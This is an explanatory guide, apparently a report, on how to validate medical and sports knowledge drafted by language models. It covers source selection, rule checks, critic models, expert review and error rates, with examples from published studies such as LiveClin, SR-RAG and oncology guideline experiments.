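# How to validate expert knowledge drafted by language models in medicine and sport

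## What these pipelines do and what accuracy means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft material that only specialists used to write, including exam questions for doctors, guideline text, training plans and answers to athletes' questions. A validation pipeline is the series of checks that these drafts go through before people rely on them. A check may be a rule that a program runs, a second language model that looks for mistakes, or a physician who assesses the draft on a form. Most pipelines combine these. Below, an "item" means one unit of drafted knowledge, such as a question with its answer, a recommendation or a decision rule. The "generator" is the model that drafts it.

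*Synthesizing the Expert* (Al-Kabbany and Kassem, 2026) presents 1,864 items for AI-assisted swimming coaching, each consisting of a question, a passage of context and an answer. Language models wrote 1,914 drafts, and the two researchers tested them against 12 rules of physiological soundness and called the items that passed "validated". How much a coach can infer from that word depends on how the pipeline works and on what "accurate" means.

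### Why teams draft with models

These pipelines use language models to draft expert knowledge mostly because experts are expensive and the best data are private. Al-Kabbany and Kassem cite both the cost of having experts label examples by hand and ethical limits on the use of athletes' biometric data.

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, observed the same pressures on one development team over twelve weeks in the summer of 2025. The team was building a chatbot to advise university teachers, but a hospital or a swimming club would face much the same problems. The developers wanted to record real consultations but gave up the idea because recording would have put off the teachers and damaged their trust. They then staged a few conversations with four participants, which produced too little material, most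 of it messy. Next, 18 paid experts typed advice to a simulated teacher and produced just over 130 dialogues. One expert could manage only two or three at a sitting before the teacher's problems began to repeat. The team then used a model to expand the collection to 1,000 synthetic dialogues, but didn't have time to check those directly before using them for training.

Drafting with a language model saves time and money. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of writing questions for *LiveClin*, a medical exam that tests AI systems with questions based on published case reports. Physicians needed 189 hours and $4,534 per 100 case reports, while a generator running on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about eight minutes and $35. Physicians then judged the questions and passed 92.5% of the human-written ones and 84.5% of the generator's. Adding a second model that criticised the drafts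 and sent them back for revision raised the generator's pass rate to 93.0% and the total cost to $222.

Checking is still expensive. Of the roughly $53,500 that Wang and colleagues budget for each half-yearly update, $45,000 goes on quality control and only $3,500 on generating the questions. Drafting with a model moves expert labour from writing to reviewing, so a team that also cuts the reviewing removes most of the expert input.

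### What can go wrong

The best measurements of possible harm come from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real requests for advice from general physicians to specialists, added 1,000 variants, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In tests that ran into mid-2026, following the best system's recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and following the worst system's in 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In over 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed.

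For sport the evidence is thinner and older. *The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published up to June 2025 and found that model-written exercise plans produced worse training effects than experts' plans in five of six direct comparisons. Newer models know more. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a test of fitness coaching, gave 15 models, including GPT-6, questions with one right answer each, and every model got all of its scored answers right. The same models earned between 81% and 92% of the points on open-ended tasks, such as designing a session for someone with sore joints, so they evidently lost points for reasons other than gaps in textbook knowledge. The judges were three language models, including GPT-5.2, which was also one of the 15 models tested.

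Bad coaching advice can kill healthy people. *Fatal and Nonfatal Drowning Outcomes Related to Dangerous Underwater Breath-Holding Behaviors*, which covers cases in New York State from 1988 to 2011, describes two fit, advanced swimmers who were preparing for a military fitness test. They deliberately hyperventilated, went underwater to practise breath control, and were found motionless minutes later. Both died, as did a teenager who had worked as a lifeguard and was swimming underwater laps to train for the Navy SEALs. All three were skilled swimmers, so an answer written for strong swimmers would have reached people like them.

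### From source to release

A pipeline starts with its *sources*. Wang and colleagues sampled 2,150 case reports published in the first half of 2025, across 72 groups of diseases. Al-Kabbany and Kassem used physiological data, the physiological literature, readings from motion sensors, and "unstructured domain expertise", which presumably covers things like coaches' notes and interviews.

The next step is *drafting*, which several model "agents" share in the swimming project. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and task. The dataset is for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Such a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training. The four clinical tools of this type had the lowest error rates in Wu and colleagues' tests,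 though they are commercial products and may differ from plain chatbots in other ways. Retrieval also spreads mistakes, because everyone who asks a similar question may get the same bad item from the collection.

The *rule checks* come next. A source-grounded rule is a checkable condition taken from a named source, for example that a session for beginners must stay below a given heart rate. Code can test some rules, most easily where a guideline already exists in computable form, while others need a model to read the text. The 12 rules of the swimming dataset belong at this stage. Fifty of the drafts did not reach the final collection.

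*Critics* are language models that read a draft and accept it, reject it or comment on it. In the LiveClin pipeline, the critic, which also ran on o3, sent each set of questions back to the generator until it found no clinical errors and rated more than 60% of the questions as demanding. The pipeline discarded sets that did not meet both conditions within ten rounds, which left 2,092. Another o3 model, the judge, cut these to 1,869.

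*Expert review* is a qualified person's decision to accept, edit or reject an item. For LiveClin, 239 physicians spent 1,772 hours on this review, with senior physicians checking the first reviewers' work. Afterwards, 1,822 sets remained. Li and colleagues followed the same order for MoveBench. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the questions, a model removed those it rated moderate or high risk, and experts approved, revised or rejected the rest.

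The last step is *release*, when the items are published under a label. The label can reflect very different amounts of human review. For *AQUA*, a language model for fish farming, Narisetty, Kattamanchi and colleagues (2025) had experts rate about 10,000 question-answer pairs. They then picked the model whose ratings best matched the experts' (identical 63% of the time) and used it to score the whole collection. They kept about 3 million pairs that scored well as "systematically validated", though experts had rated almost none of them.

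It is unclear where the swimming dataset falls on this range. In their abstract, Al-Kabbany and Kassem mention the 12 rules and give the two totals, but they do not list the rules or say who wrote them, or whether code or a model applied them. They do not mention a critic, although one of the several agents may have acted as one. They also do not say whether a coach or a physiologist reviewed the drafts, so human experts may have read every item or none. Until those details are known, it is safest to take "validated" to mean that an item passed 12 tests of physiological soundness.

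### Four questions inside "accurate"

Whether an item is accurate involves four separate questions, and a team can settle one while leaving the other three open. In an invented example, a swimmer asks how to get further underwater on one breath. The generator, working from a coach's notes, drafts an answer that recommends taking ten fast, deep breaths, which delay the urge to breathe, and then swimming repeated 25-metre lengths underwater with short rests.

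Faithfulness is the usual term for agreement between an item and its source, whether or not the source is right. The swimming item is faithful if the notes recommend exactly what it says. If the notes had said 15 metres, the item would be unfaithful, and a checker who knew nothing about swimming could catch the error.

The coach's notes have the mechanism right but the recommendation dangerously wrong. Fast, deep breathing, or hyperventilation, does delay the urge to breathe. It lowers the carbon dioxide in arterial blood, as *Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response* explains, and rising carbon dioxide normally makes a swimmer come up for air. But oxygen keeps falling, so the swimmer can black out before feeling any need to surface. *The physiology of survival* cites the International Life Saving Federation's medical advice to actively discourage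 hyperventilation as a way of staying under longer. Comparing the item with the notes will not reveal this error.

If the fast breathing is deleted, every remaining sentence in the answer may be true, but the answer is still bad because it leaves out something important. Nobody should practise breath-holding without direct supervision, according to *The application of breath-holding in sports*, and the supervisor needs a threshold for stopping the attempt. Omissions like this are hard to spot because no sentence is wrong, so the reviewer has to know what the answer should include.

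Even with the warning added, the item may not apply to the person asking. *In at the deep end* reports that artistic swimmers' faces were underwater for 59% to 81% of the time in medal-winning routines at the 2023 world championships. Hard underwater lengths are part of training for these swimmers, with a coach watching from the deck, though the risk of a blackout never goes away. The same lengths are poor advice for a teenager alone in a public pool. They are also poor advice for someone who has been fasting or has just exercised hard, since both make a blackout more likely. In medicine, *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* explains that a proper exercise prescription must account for illnesses, medication and contraindications (reasons why a particular person should not do a particular exercise). Because a stored item isn't written for a particular reader, either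 its text must state whom it is for or the system that uses it must find out who is asking.

Published pipelines differ in which of these questions they ask reviewers. LiveClin's physicians checked that each question agreed with the source case and that a test-taker could deduce the answer from the information given. Those criteria are sensible for an exam about one documented patient, but they would be weak for advice to the next patient because neither covers whether the doctors in the case report chose well. Wu and colleagues based all their scoring on what a good answer must include and what it must avoid. Li and colleagues score scientific accuracy separately from safety, and for training plans they use separate criteria for whether the plan suits the user's ability, surroundings and injuries. Two papers that both report 93% accuracy may therefore have measured different things.

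### Four rates

Once a team has decided what counts as a wrong item, it can use four rates to describe how well its filters work. A filter here is anything that can reject a draft, whether a rule, a critic or an expert.

The detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the filter rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. The acceptance rate is the share of all drafts that pass, and the remaining error rate is the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. For example, if 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and the filter rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones, its detection rate is 60% and its false rejection rate is 10%. It accepts 85 drafts, an acceptance rate of 85%, and 4 of them are wrong, so the remaining error rate is about 4.7%.

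A detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, since a filter that rejected everything would catch every error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports experiments with language models as judges of medical text. In a test on omissions, the judges caught 8.3% of the notes with something left out and wrongly rejected 6.5% of the sound notes, which is hardly better than rejecting at random. On a different set of texts, labelled by physicians, instructing the judge to check for completeness as well raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%. It also raised false rejections from 52.8% to 72.9%, so the judge was rejecting more texts but was no better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

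The remaining error rate matters most to people who will use the items, but it is the hardest figure to get because someone has to find out which accepted items are wrong. The acceptance rate only requires counting items before and after filtering, which is probably why papers report it so often. It can be high because the drafts were good or because the filter was lax, so we can't infer the swimming dataset's error rate from its 97% acceptance rate. In LiveClin, 85% of the question sets passed every check. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), two clinicians reviewed each model-written question about patient records, and 508 of 675 (75%) passed. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians rejected 60 of the 110 model-written ethical dilemmas that reached them, even though they could have edited them instead.

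## Choosing sources and drafting from them

Comparing a draft with its source can't reveal the source's own mistakes, so a team has to decide which sources to trust, and for which readers, before it generates anything. It also has to decide how to draft, because a model makes different errors when it takes single facts from single documents than when it writes a long text from many.

### Strength, date and country

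Medicine has long ranked evidence by type of study. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, used such a ranking for SR-RAG, a retrieval system that answers questions about rehabilitation after sports injuries. They read each document's abstract and graded the document from A to E. Guidelines and expert consensus got an A, systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which pool earlier studies) a B, and randomised controlled trials a C. Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning a treatment, got a D, and all other research an E.

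Grades like these are quick to assign but crude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their grades don't reflect the quality of the individual study, so a trial with eight participants gets the same C as a trial with eight hundred. Putting expert consensus at the top is also debatable, because many traditional rankings put expert opinion at the bottom and a consensus statement can rest on very little evidence. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, accounts for the quality of the evidence itself, including its risk of bias, but it takes much more expert time.

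A ranking that suits questions about benefit can also be wrong for questions about harm. No ethics committee would let researchers randomise swimmers to hyperventilate before underwater laps, so the evidence on blackouts is mostly physiology and case reports. The New York drowning report would probably get an E on this scale, below a small trial that found faster times after breath-hold training. It is safer to keep warnings about serious harm out of the ranking and accept a credible case report as enough support for a warning.

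A strong source can be out of date. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "220 minus age", a formula for maximum heart rate that can be well off for an individual. The 2025 edition of the American College of Sports Medicine's guidelines replaced it with a different method for judging whether a person's heart rate responds normally to exercise. An item drafted faithfully from an older textbook would still be behind current practice. Guidelines go out of date at different speeds, so each source record needs a publication date and the date someone last confirmed that the source was current.

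Guidelines also differ between countries, partly because regulators approve different drugs. A generator given the local guideline may still follow foreign ones it learned from in training. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* describes a test for this. The researchers wrote 30 fictitious cases in which US advice on medical imaging disagrees with another country's, and compared the answers of three models from 2024 and 2025 with the conflicting guidelines. Before drafting, a team could write a dozen such cases for its own field in an afternoon.

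### Why sport is harder

A team has fewer findings to rely on in sport science. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) describes repeats of 25 experiments published in leading journals between 2016 and 2021. The original experiments averaged 17 participants, and all reported a statistically significant effect. The repeats averaged 33 participants. Fourteen found a significant effect again, but only seven of those (28% of the 25) found an effect of a size compatible with the original. The effect was smaller in 22 of the 25 repeats, and the median drop was 75%.

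Twenty-five experiments can't represent a whole field, and Murphy and colleagues admit that some of their repeats were too small to detect a real effect reliably. It is harder to dismiss their finding that effects shrank when the experiments were repeated. A generator given one paper on a new interval session will repeat the improvement reported there, so the resulting item will match the paper but probably overstate the benefit. If only one small study supports a practice, the item should give the direction of the effect but not its size.

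A study's participants also limit where its findings can be used. The basic rule, given in *Engaging athletes as research participants* (a document analysis of sport science papers), is to apply findings only to people and situations like those in the study. This often leaves few findings to apply to women. *Gender Differences in the Incidence and Types of Sports Injuries* cites a count of 5,261 sport science studies from 2014 to 2020, of which 31% had only male participants and 6% only female ones. Studies that include both sexes don't fill the gap. In *Aerobic Exercise Training and VO2max*, a review of endurance training research, only 18 of 239 mixed studies had equal numbers, and 59% had more men than women. The generator should therefore copy the participants' sex, age and level of training into every item it drafts from a study, even where the paper's conclusion leaves them out.

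Coaches rely on much that nobody has tested. Sandbakk, Tønnessen and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Practice Training Characteristics Within Olympic Endurance Sports*, questioned 12 Norwegian coaches whose athletes had won more than 380 international medals. All 12 plan the year by traditional periodization, which starts with a high volume of mostly easy training, then reduces the volume and adds harder, more race-specific work as competitions approach. Researchers have not verified that model or its main rival, block periodization. The coaches also cut training volume before major competitions by less than research generally recommends. *The Training and Development of Elite Sprint Performance* found a "considerable gap" between science and practice in sprinting too. One explanation it offers is that researchers examine isolated variables under standard conditions, while coaches have to make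 a whole programme work.

When coaches and research disagree, it is unclear which is right. Medals show that a method can work with exceptional athletes, but Sandbakk and colleagues did not interview unsuccessful coaches, who may train their athletes in much the same way. Research is also limited, since few studies involve truly elite performers, as *Tough Love*, a paper on high-performance coaching, points out. Leaving out coaching knowledge isn't realistic because, according to *Futureproofing triathlon*, coaches mostly learn informally, from each other and from experience, and have trouble finding research they can use.

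The best a team can do is keep this knowledge and label it. An item could state that a practice is common among medal-winning coaches but that no trial has tested it. The swimming dataset's single label, "validated", doesn't distinguish common practices from those tested in trials.

### When sources conflict

Comparing the dates, countries and populations of two sources resolves many conflicts between them. If one guideline is for adults and the other for children, both can stay, as separate items labeled with the population each covers. If one guideline replaces the other, only the newer one stays. If they come from different countries, the one that applies in the readers' country stays.

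Choosing between two sources is difficult when both apply to the same person. For someone with high blood pressure and advanced kidney disease, for instance, one guideline may recommend plenty of potassium-rich fruit and vegetables while another restricts potassium. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* tested nine models on 76 invented patients with such conflicts, in Turkish and in English. A panel of language models graded the 1,368 answers against dietitian-approved checklists, and a dietitian's blinded ratings agreed with the panel on nine of ten checklist items.

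The stronger models covered most of each checklist, but their drafts most needed review on the items about resolving conflicting recommendations. More than a quarter of all answers received a safety-critical flag. The GPT and Claude models did much better, with clinical hazards in fewer than 8% of their answers. That is still too many to let a generator resolve such conflicts alone. The generator should present both recommendations with their sources and leave the decision to an expert, who may conclude that both are reasonable.

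### Organising evidence for retrieval

SR-RAG builds the strength of evidence and the population into the retrieval system. A language model first extracts facts from the documents into a knowledge graph, a network whose points represent things such as treatments or groups of patients and whose links represent the relations between them. The types of point follow PICO, a standard scheme that divides clinical questions into population, intervention, comparator (the alternative treatment) and outcome. The graph also has points for contraindications and fields for age, dose and supervision. It covers 21 conditions, such as ankle sprains and low back pain, with 357,844 points and 371,226 links.

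When a question comes in, the system retrieves candidate passages and ranks them by a simple formula:

score = 1.035 × relevance + grade adjustment

Relevance is a ranking model's estimate of how well the passage fits the question. The adjustment is 0 for grade A, −0.13 for B, −0.26 for C, −0.39 for D and −0.52 for E, so a grade E passage outranks a guideline only if its relevance is about 0.5 higher. Zhang and colleagues fitted these values to 983 training questions, requiring that a lower grade never get a better adjustment.

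They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, to answer 327 test questions. Removing the grade adjustment made little difference. The share of supporting passages that reached the top ten went from 81.2% to 81.0%, and the match between the answers and the expected PICO elements went from 78.8% to 76.8%. Replacing the PICO types in the graph with generic ones lowered the match more, to 70.1%, but raised faithfulness from 81.9% to 83.4%. The answers agreed slightly better with their sources but fit the patients in the questions worse, so a team that measured only faithfulness would have mistaken this for an improvement.

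Five sports rehabilitation experts rated SR-RAG's answers to 20 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.66 for fit with the PICO elements to 4.84 for faithfulness, with 4.71 for factual accuracy and 4.72 for safety. These scores are high, but 20 questions are few for 21 conditions, and a high average for safety doesn't rule out a dangerous answer. The experts also saw a model-written reference answer, which may have influenced their ratings.

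Models also produced much of the answer key for the automatic tests. GPT-4o wrote the questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled which passages supported an answer, and four graduate students cut about 2,000 questions to 1,637. To check the key, two people labelled the supporting passages and PICO elements of 80 test questions from scratch, and a third settled their disagreements. Against the human labels, SR-RAG's retrieval score fell from 81.2% to 79.1% and its PICO match from 78.8% to 76.2%, but it still scored higher than the two rival systems. This is decent evidence that SR-RAG's lead did not come from using a model-made key. The check did not test whether the advice is right, because the annotators judged which passages support an answer without assessing whether the passages themselves were correct.

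### Models as guideline authors

Writing a whole guideline is much harder than answering one question. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could update guidelines from Onkopedia, the official portal of the blood and cancer medicine societies in the German-speaking countries. The societies were about to publish a new version of their guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, and had kept all drafts confidential. In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 version to two models with web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and asked them to propose updates based on evidence published since then. The official revision came out in October, and two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in it.

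Gemini captured 36.7% of the changes and o4-mini-high captured 40%, with half a point for each partly correct prediction. A third clinician, who did not know which model had written which draft, scored them at 35% and 38.3%. Both models did best on disease classification. They scored 10% on diagnosis and staging, and they missed all four changes to radiotherapy.

A missed change isn't always a mistake, since the committee may have overlooked things too. The committee had also rewritten large parts of the guideline, which made the task harder than a routine update. The errors in the drafts are more worrying. The researchers counted 62 in o4-mini-high's and 36 in Gemini's. o4-mini-high invented 12 studies and gave wrong data for real ones 15 times. Both models tended to overstate the evidence, for example by predicting that a new drug combination would replace standard chemotherapy when the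 committee kept the two as alternatives. About a fifth of the sources in each draft were news reports.

The models also applied foreign standards in German guidance. They presented belinostat and pralatrexate (approved in the US) and darinaparsin (approved in Japan) as the current standard of care, although Onkopedia follows the European regulator. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for international guidelines. Naming the relevant regulator in the prompt would be easy to try.

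o4-mini-high's draft got worse as it went on. Knauer and colleagues checked each trial endpoint in it, meaning a measured result such as median survival. In the first half 11 of 13 were correct (84.6%), and in the second half 5 of 13 (38.5%). They call this "attention dilution" but accept that other technical limits could have caused it. With 13 endpoints in each half of a single draft the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the later parts of a guideline may simply deal with less-studied situations. Gemini got 20 of 23 endpoints right overall.

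In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether models could report individual studies accurately. They asked seven models for ten details of each of 80 landmark cancer trials, such as the number of participants and the main result. With web search, o4-mini-high scored 99.2%. Gemini scored 94.8% with search and 82.3% without it. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 77.6%, and the two smallest models scored below 20%.

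The models received only the names of the trials, so they had to find or remember everything else. The small models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would extract data from a document in the prompt. The 99.2% may also overstate how well a model would do on an obscure study, such as one of 17 swimmers, because the web has far more descriptions of landmark trials. The scoring was also lenient in places, giving half a point for a result that was off by up to ten percentage points. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both of their models, so all these percentages are probably out of date.

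### Errors in published guidelines

In their third experiment, in December 2025, Knauer and colleagues used the same two models to look for errors in 28 Onkopedia guidelines that the societies had updated that year. Gemini read each guideline and listed suspected errors, o4-mini-high checked and filtered the list, and the researchers verified the flagged errors by hand. They found a median of 16.5 language and formal errors per guideline, mostly grammatical mistakes but also misspelt names of diseases and chemotherapy protocols.

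Most of the guidelines also contained content errors. None was severe by the study's definition, but several could have affected treatment. One guideline gave a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. A doctor who used the formula could have classed a high-risk patient as low-risk and chosen the wrong first treatment. Another guideline described a maintenance therapy as off-label although regulators had recently approved that use.

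Running the models for the audit cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and verifying their flags took a person 10 to 15 minutes. But nobody reread the 28 guidelines in full to find errors the models had missed, so the study gives no detection rate, and a guideline with no flags may still contain serious errors.

So even a recent official guideline needs checking. If a team had converted the faulty Sokal formula into code, its rule check would have rejected correct items and passed wrong ones. Before drafting, it is worth auditing the sources in a similar way and comparing every formula, dose and threshold with the original publication. The original can also be wrong. In the drafting experiment, a model copied an invalid trial registration number from a journal article into its text.

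### Drafting questions one guideline at a time

A team that needs thousands of items can have the generator work through its sources one by one. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fully Open Meditron* to produce training material for medical language models from 46,469 clinical guidelines by 16 institutions. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, one full guideline per call and told it to write exactly ten multiple-choice questions based only on that text. Each question had to describe a realistic patient and use common diagnostic mistakes as the wrong options. The generator wrote the answers in the same call, each with an explanation that did not mention the guideline.

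The result was 145,681 questions. Ten from each of the 46,469 guidelines would have made about 465,000. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also count only 16,300 source documents when they compare the questions with their sources, so the questions probably come from about a third of the guidelines.

Before the full run, four physicians reviewed the prompts and three sample items for each prompt template. At their request, the team excluded weak sources such as WikiDoc, a medical wiki, and phrasing too centred on the United States. The team also changed its instructions on "outdated" content so that the generator would keep treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. This kind of review can reveal a bad prompt but can't show how many of the 145,681 questions are wrong, a limit stated in the paper. The test scores of models trained on the material don't show this either. A model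 trained without the guideline questions scored 54.3% on medical tests, slightly higher than the 53.8% scored by one trained with them.

In a reference collection, the explanation for each item should cite the guideline behind it, because a reviewer needs the title, year, country and exact passage to check the item, and the team needs them again when the guideline changes. Explanations for exam questions can reasonably leave the guideline out.

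For questions with a known correct answer, the Meditron pipeline also checks the generator's output against that answer. The generator writes its reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the label, and if they differ the generator tries again, up to eight times. The finished item therefore gives the labelled answer, but its reasoning may still be unsound. Random guessing among four options would produce the right answer at least once in eight tries 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Models do better than random guessing, but on the questions they most often get wrong, the extra tries give them more chances to reach the right answer by a bad argument.

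If the label is wrong, redrafting throws away correct answers and keeps the first draft that argues for the wrong one. A question that the generator wrote from a guideline has no independent label, so a match with the generator's own answer shows only that the model is consistent. This is one reason critics should be independent of the generator. Open-ended advice, such as a training plan, has no answer letter to compare. Where redrafting is possible, a team should record how many tries each item took and send any that succeeded only after several to an expert.

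### Many small extractions or one long synthesis

o4-mini-high got 99.2% of the details right when it dealt with one well-known trial at a time, and 61.5% of the endpoints right in its long draft. This isn't a clean comparison, since the tasks also differed in language, scoring and choice of studies. But the gap is wide enough to make small extractions the safer default. They are also easier to check. A reviewer can compare one number with one passage in under a minute, whereas in a long draft someone first has to work out where each sentence came from. An invented study is especially expensive, because the reviewer has to search for a while before concluding that it doesn't exist.

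Extracting single facts from documents also has drawbacks, and the most serious is lost context. A generator could extract from a physiology paper that hyperventilation prolongs breath-holding and omit the warning on another page. A generator that processes one document at a time also can't detect when two documents disagree. It will draft a faithful item from each, and a retrieval system may then return whichever item is worded more like the question. Finally, somebody still has to decide which findings matter most and how strongly to recommend each option. For the lymphoma guideline, this work and the rest of the conventional update ran from February 2024 to October 2025.

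SR-RAG falls between the two because it writes each short answer from at most 12 passages. By an automatic measure, about 18% of the statements in DeepSeek-V3's answers still lacked support in the retrieved passages, although the five experts gave faithfulness nearly full marks on their 20 questions.

A reasonable compromise is to extract information from the sources before drafting. For each source, the generator fills in fixed fields, including the population, dose, result, any exceptions and the supporting passage. Experts correct these extracts and resolve conflicts between them. The generator then writes one recommendation at a time from the approved extracts, including their exceptions, and a program checks that every number in the text appears in an extract. This takes more steps and more expert time at the start than asking for a finished guideline. Knauer and colleagues recommend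 a similar division of labour, in which experts judge the evidence and local rules while models extract data, watch for new studies and audit the text before publication. They have tested some of these tasks separately, but not the whole workflow.

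## Turning sources into rules and checking drafts against them

A program can check that every number in a draft also appears in an approved extract, but a correct number can still be in the wrong place. For example, a heart rate meant for hard intervals might end up in advice about gentle walking. Catching that kind of error takes a rule. Once a team has written one, the program can apply it consistently to 100,000 items at almost no cost. But the rule itself may be wrong, as one based on the faulty Sokal formula would be, and a program that misreads a draft will apply even a correct rule to the wrong claim.

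### Three kinds of rule

*Competition rules* are true because a governing body decided them, so no experiment can refute them. If the rulebook requires athletes to finish a squat with their hips and knees fully extended, a squat that ends with bent knees doesn't count. An item that agrees with the current rulebook is right, though the rule may change next season. In *KD-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared CrossFit's 2021 and 2025 rules for the double under, a jump in which the rope passes under the feet twice. The 2025 version added grounds for refusing a repetition.

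*Guideline rules* record a panel's judgement about evidence. An item that passes one agrees with the panel, but the panel may have judged badly or not had this particular patient in mind. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had an experienced clinician review 73 patients whose records had triggered one of eight coded rules about risky prescribing. The clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action for 51 of the patients (70%).

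Agreement varied by rule. It was nine out of nine for anti-inflammatory drugs in people with a peptic ulcer, but only five out of ten for missing liver tests in people on methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug. These numbers are tiny, though flat prohibitions plausibly have fewer exceptions than monitoring schedules. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the clinician found another problem with the patient's treatment, so even a mistaken flag usually led to a patient worth reviewing. Normand and colleagues started with ten rules and dropped two because of errors in the code.

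*Empirical bounds* are estimates from measurements, and experts often disagree about them. In the American Heart Association's *Target Heart Rates Chart*, moderate exercise means about 50% to 70% of maximum heart rate, with the maximum estimated as 220 minus age. For a 50-year-old, that is 85 to 119 beats per minute. The Merck Manuals' *Estimating Target Heart Rate* uses the same formula but stops at 60%, or 102 beats. A doctor quoted in Harvard Health's *Feel the beat of heart rate training* estimates the maximum as 200 minus half the age, and the article recommends 60% to 75% of it, which gives 105 to 131. The Merck and Harvard ranges don't overlap. The swimming dataset's 12 rules of physiological soundness presumably include bounds of this kind.

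The response to a failed check should depend on the kind of rule. A program can safely reject an item that breaks a current competition rule. If an item breaks a guideline rule, a reviewer should compare it with the guideline text, because the draft may describe a legitimate exception. If an item falls outside an empirical bound, a reviewer should check both the item and the bound, since either may be wrong.

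### Converting a cancer guideline into code

Most clinical guidelines exist only as prose, and turning them into code has traditionally taken a lot of manual work. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to convert guidance on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer into code. The guidance comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England and Wales.

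The target language was answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. The conversion has three steps.

1. The model lists the *constants*, meaning the things the guideline is about, such as "obstructive jaundice" or "pancreatic protocol CT". It sorts them into categories based on SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms.
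2. It defines *predicates*, which express relations. For instance, *have* links a patient to a symptom and *offer* links a patient to a procedure.
3. It combines the two into *rules*.

One of the rules in the paper looks like this:

`offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice").`

The sign `:-` means "if", so the rule in plain English is "if the patient has obstructive jaundice, offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan". When several conditions separated by commas follow the sign, all of them must hold.

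For advice about a patient, the model turns a written description into facts, using only predicates that appear in the rules' conditions. For a patient with a blocked bile duct, it should write `have("obstructive jaundice")`. The solver then combines the facts with the rules and derives the recommendation to offer the scan. This last step uses no language model, so the same facts always lead to the same recommendations, and a doctor can trace each one to the rule that produced it.

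Gupta and colleagues built the system to advise on patients, but a team could also use it to check drafts. The team would run the patient case from a drafted question through the solver and compare the result with the drafted answer.

The pancreatic guideline became 40 rules and the lung guideline 56. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original statement, helped by a plain-English version of the code. They classed most rules as correct. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.716 for each guideline. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

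κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.716, the clinicians mostly agreed, but they still differed over some rules even with both texts in front of them. If only one person checks a team's rules, the team won't find out which ones are open to dispute.

Working in steps didn't clearly make the rules more accurate. When the model wrote the rules in one go from the same six worked examples, it did slightly better on lung cancer, though the difference could be due to chance, and it left more of the guideline untranslated. The main advantage of the steps is that an expert can read the list of constants and correct a bad one before the model uses it in a dozen rules. Without any examples, the model failed to produce valid programs.

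Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. They counted a recommendation as correct if it matched a clinician-validated reading of the guideline, so the test measured only faithfulness to the guideline. Precision, the share of the program's recommendations that were correct, averaged 0.894. Recall, the share of all correct recommendations that the program produced, averaged 0.766. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.825.

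For checking drafts, the low recall is the bigger problem. If the program fails to derive a recommendation, it can't detect that a draft has left it out. The program misses nearly a quarter of the recommendations, so many incomplete drafts would pass. Imperfect precision would sometimes make it reject a correct draft for omitting something the guideline doesn't recommend.

### What the conversion lost

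The most common mistake in the rules was a missing detail. The model left out qualifiers such as "urgent", or wrote `need("surveillance")` without recording that the surveillance was for pancreatic cancer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the predicates the model defined, most of which had room for only one constant and so couldn't hold a second detail.

The clinicians had a category for rules like these, "missing key information", which the study defines as incomplete but still clinically effective. That standard is reasonable if the reader is a doctor who can fill in the gap, but it is too lenient for checking drafts. If a rule has lost the word "urgent", an answer that lets a patient with suspected cancer wait for months will pass.

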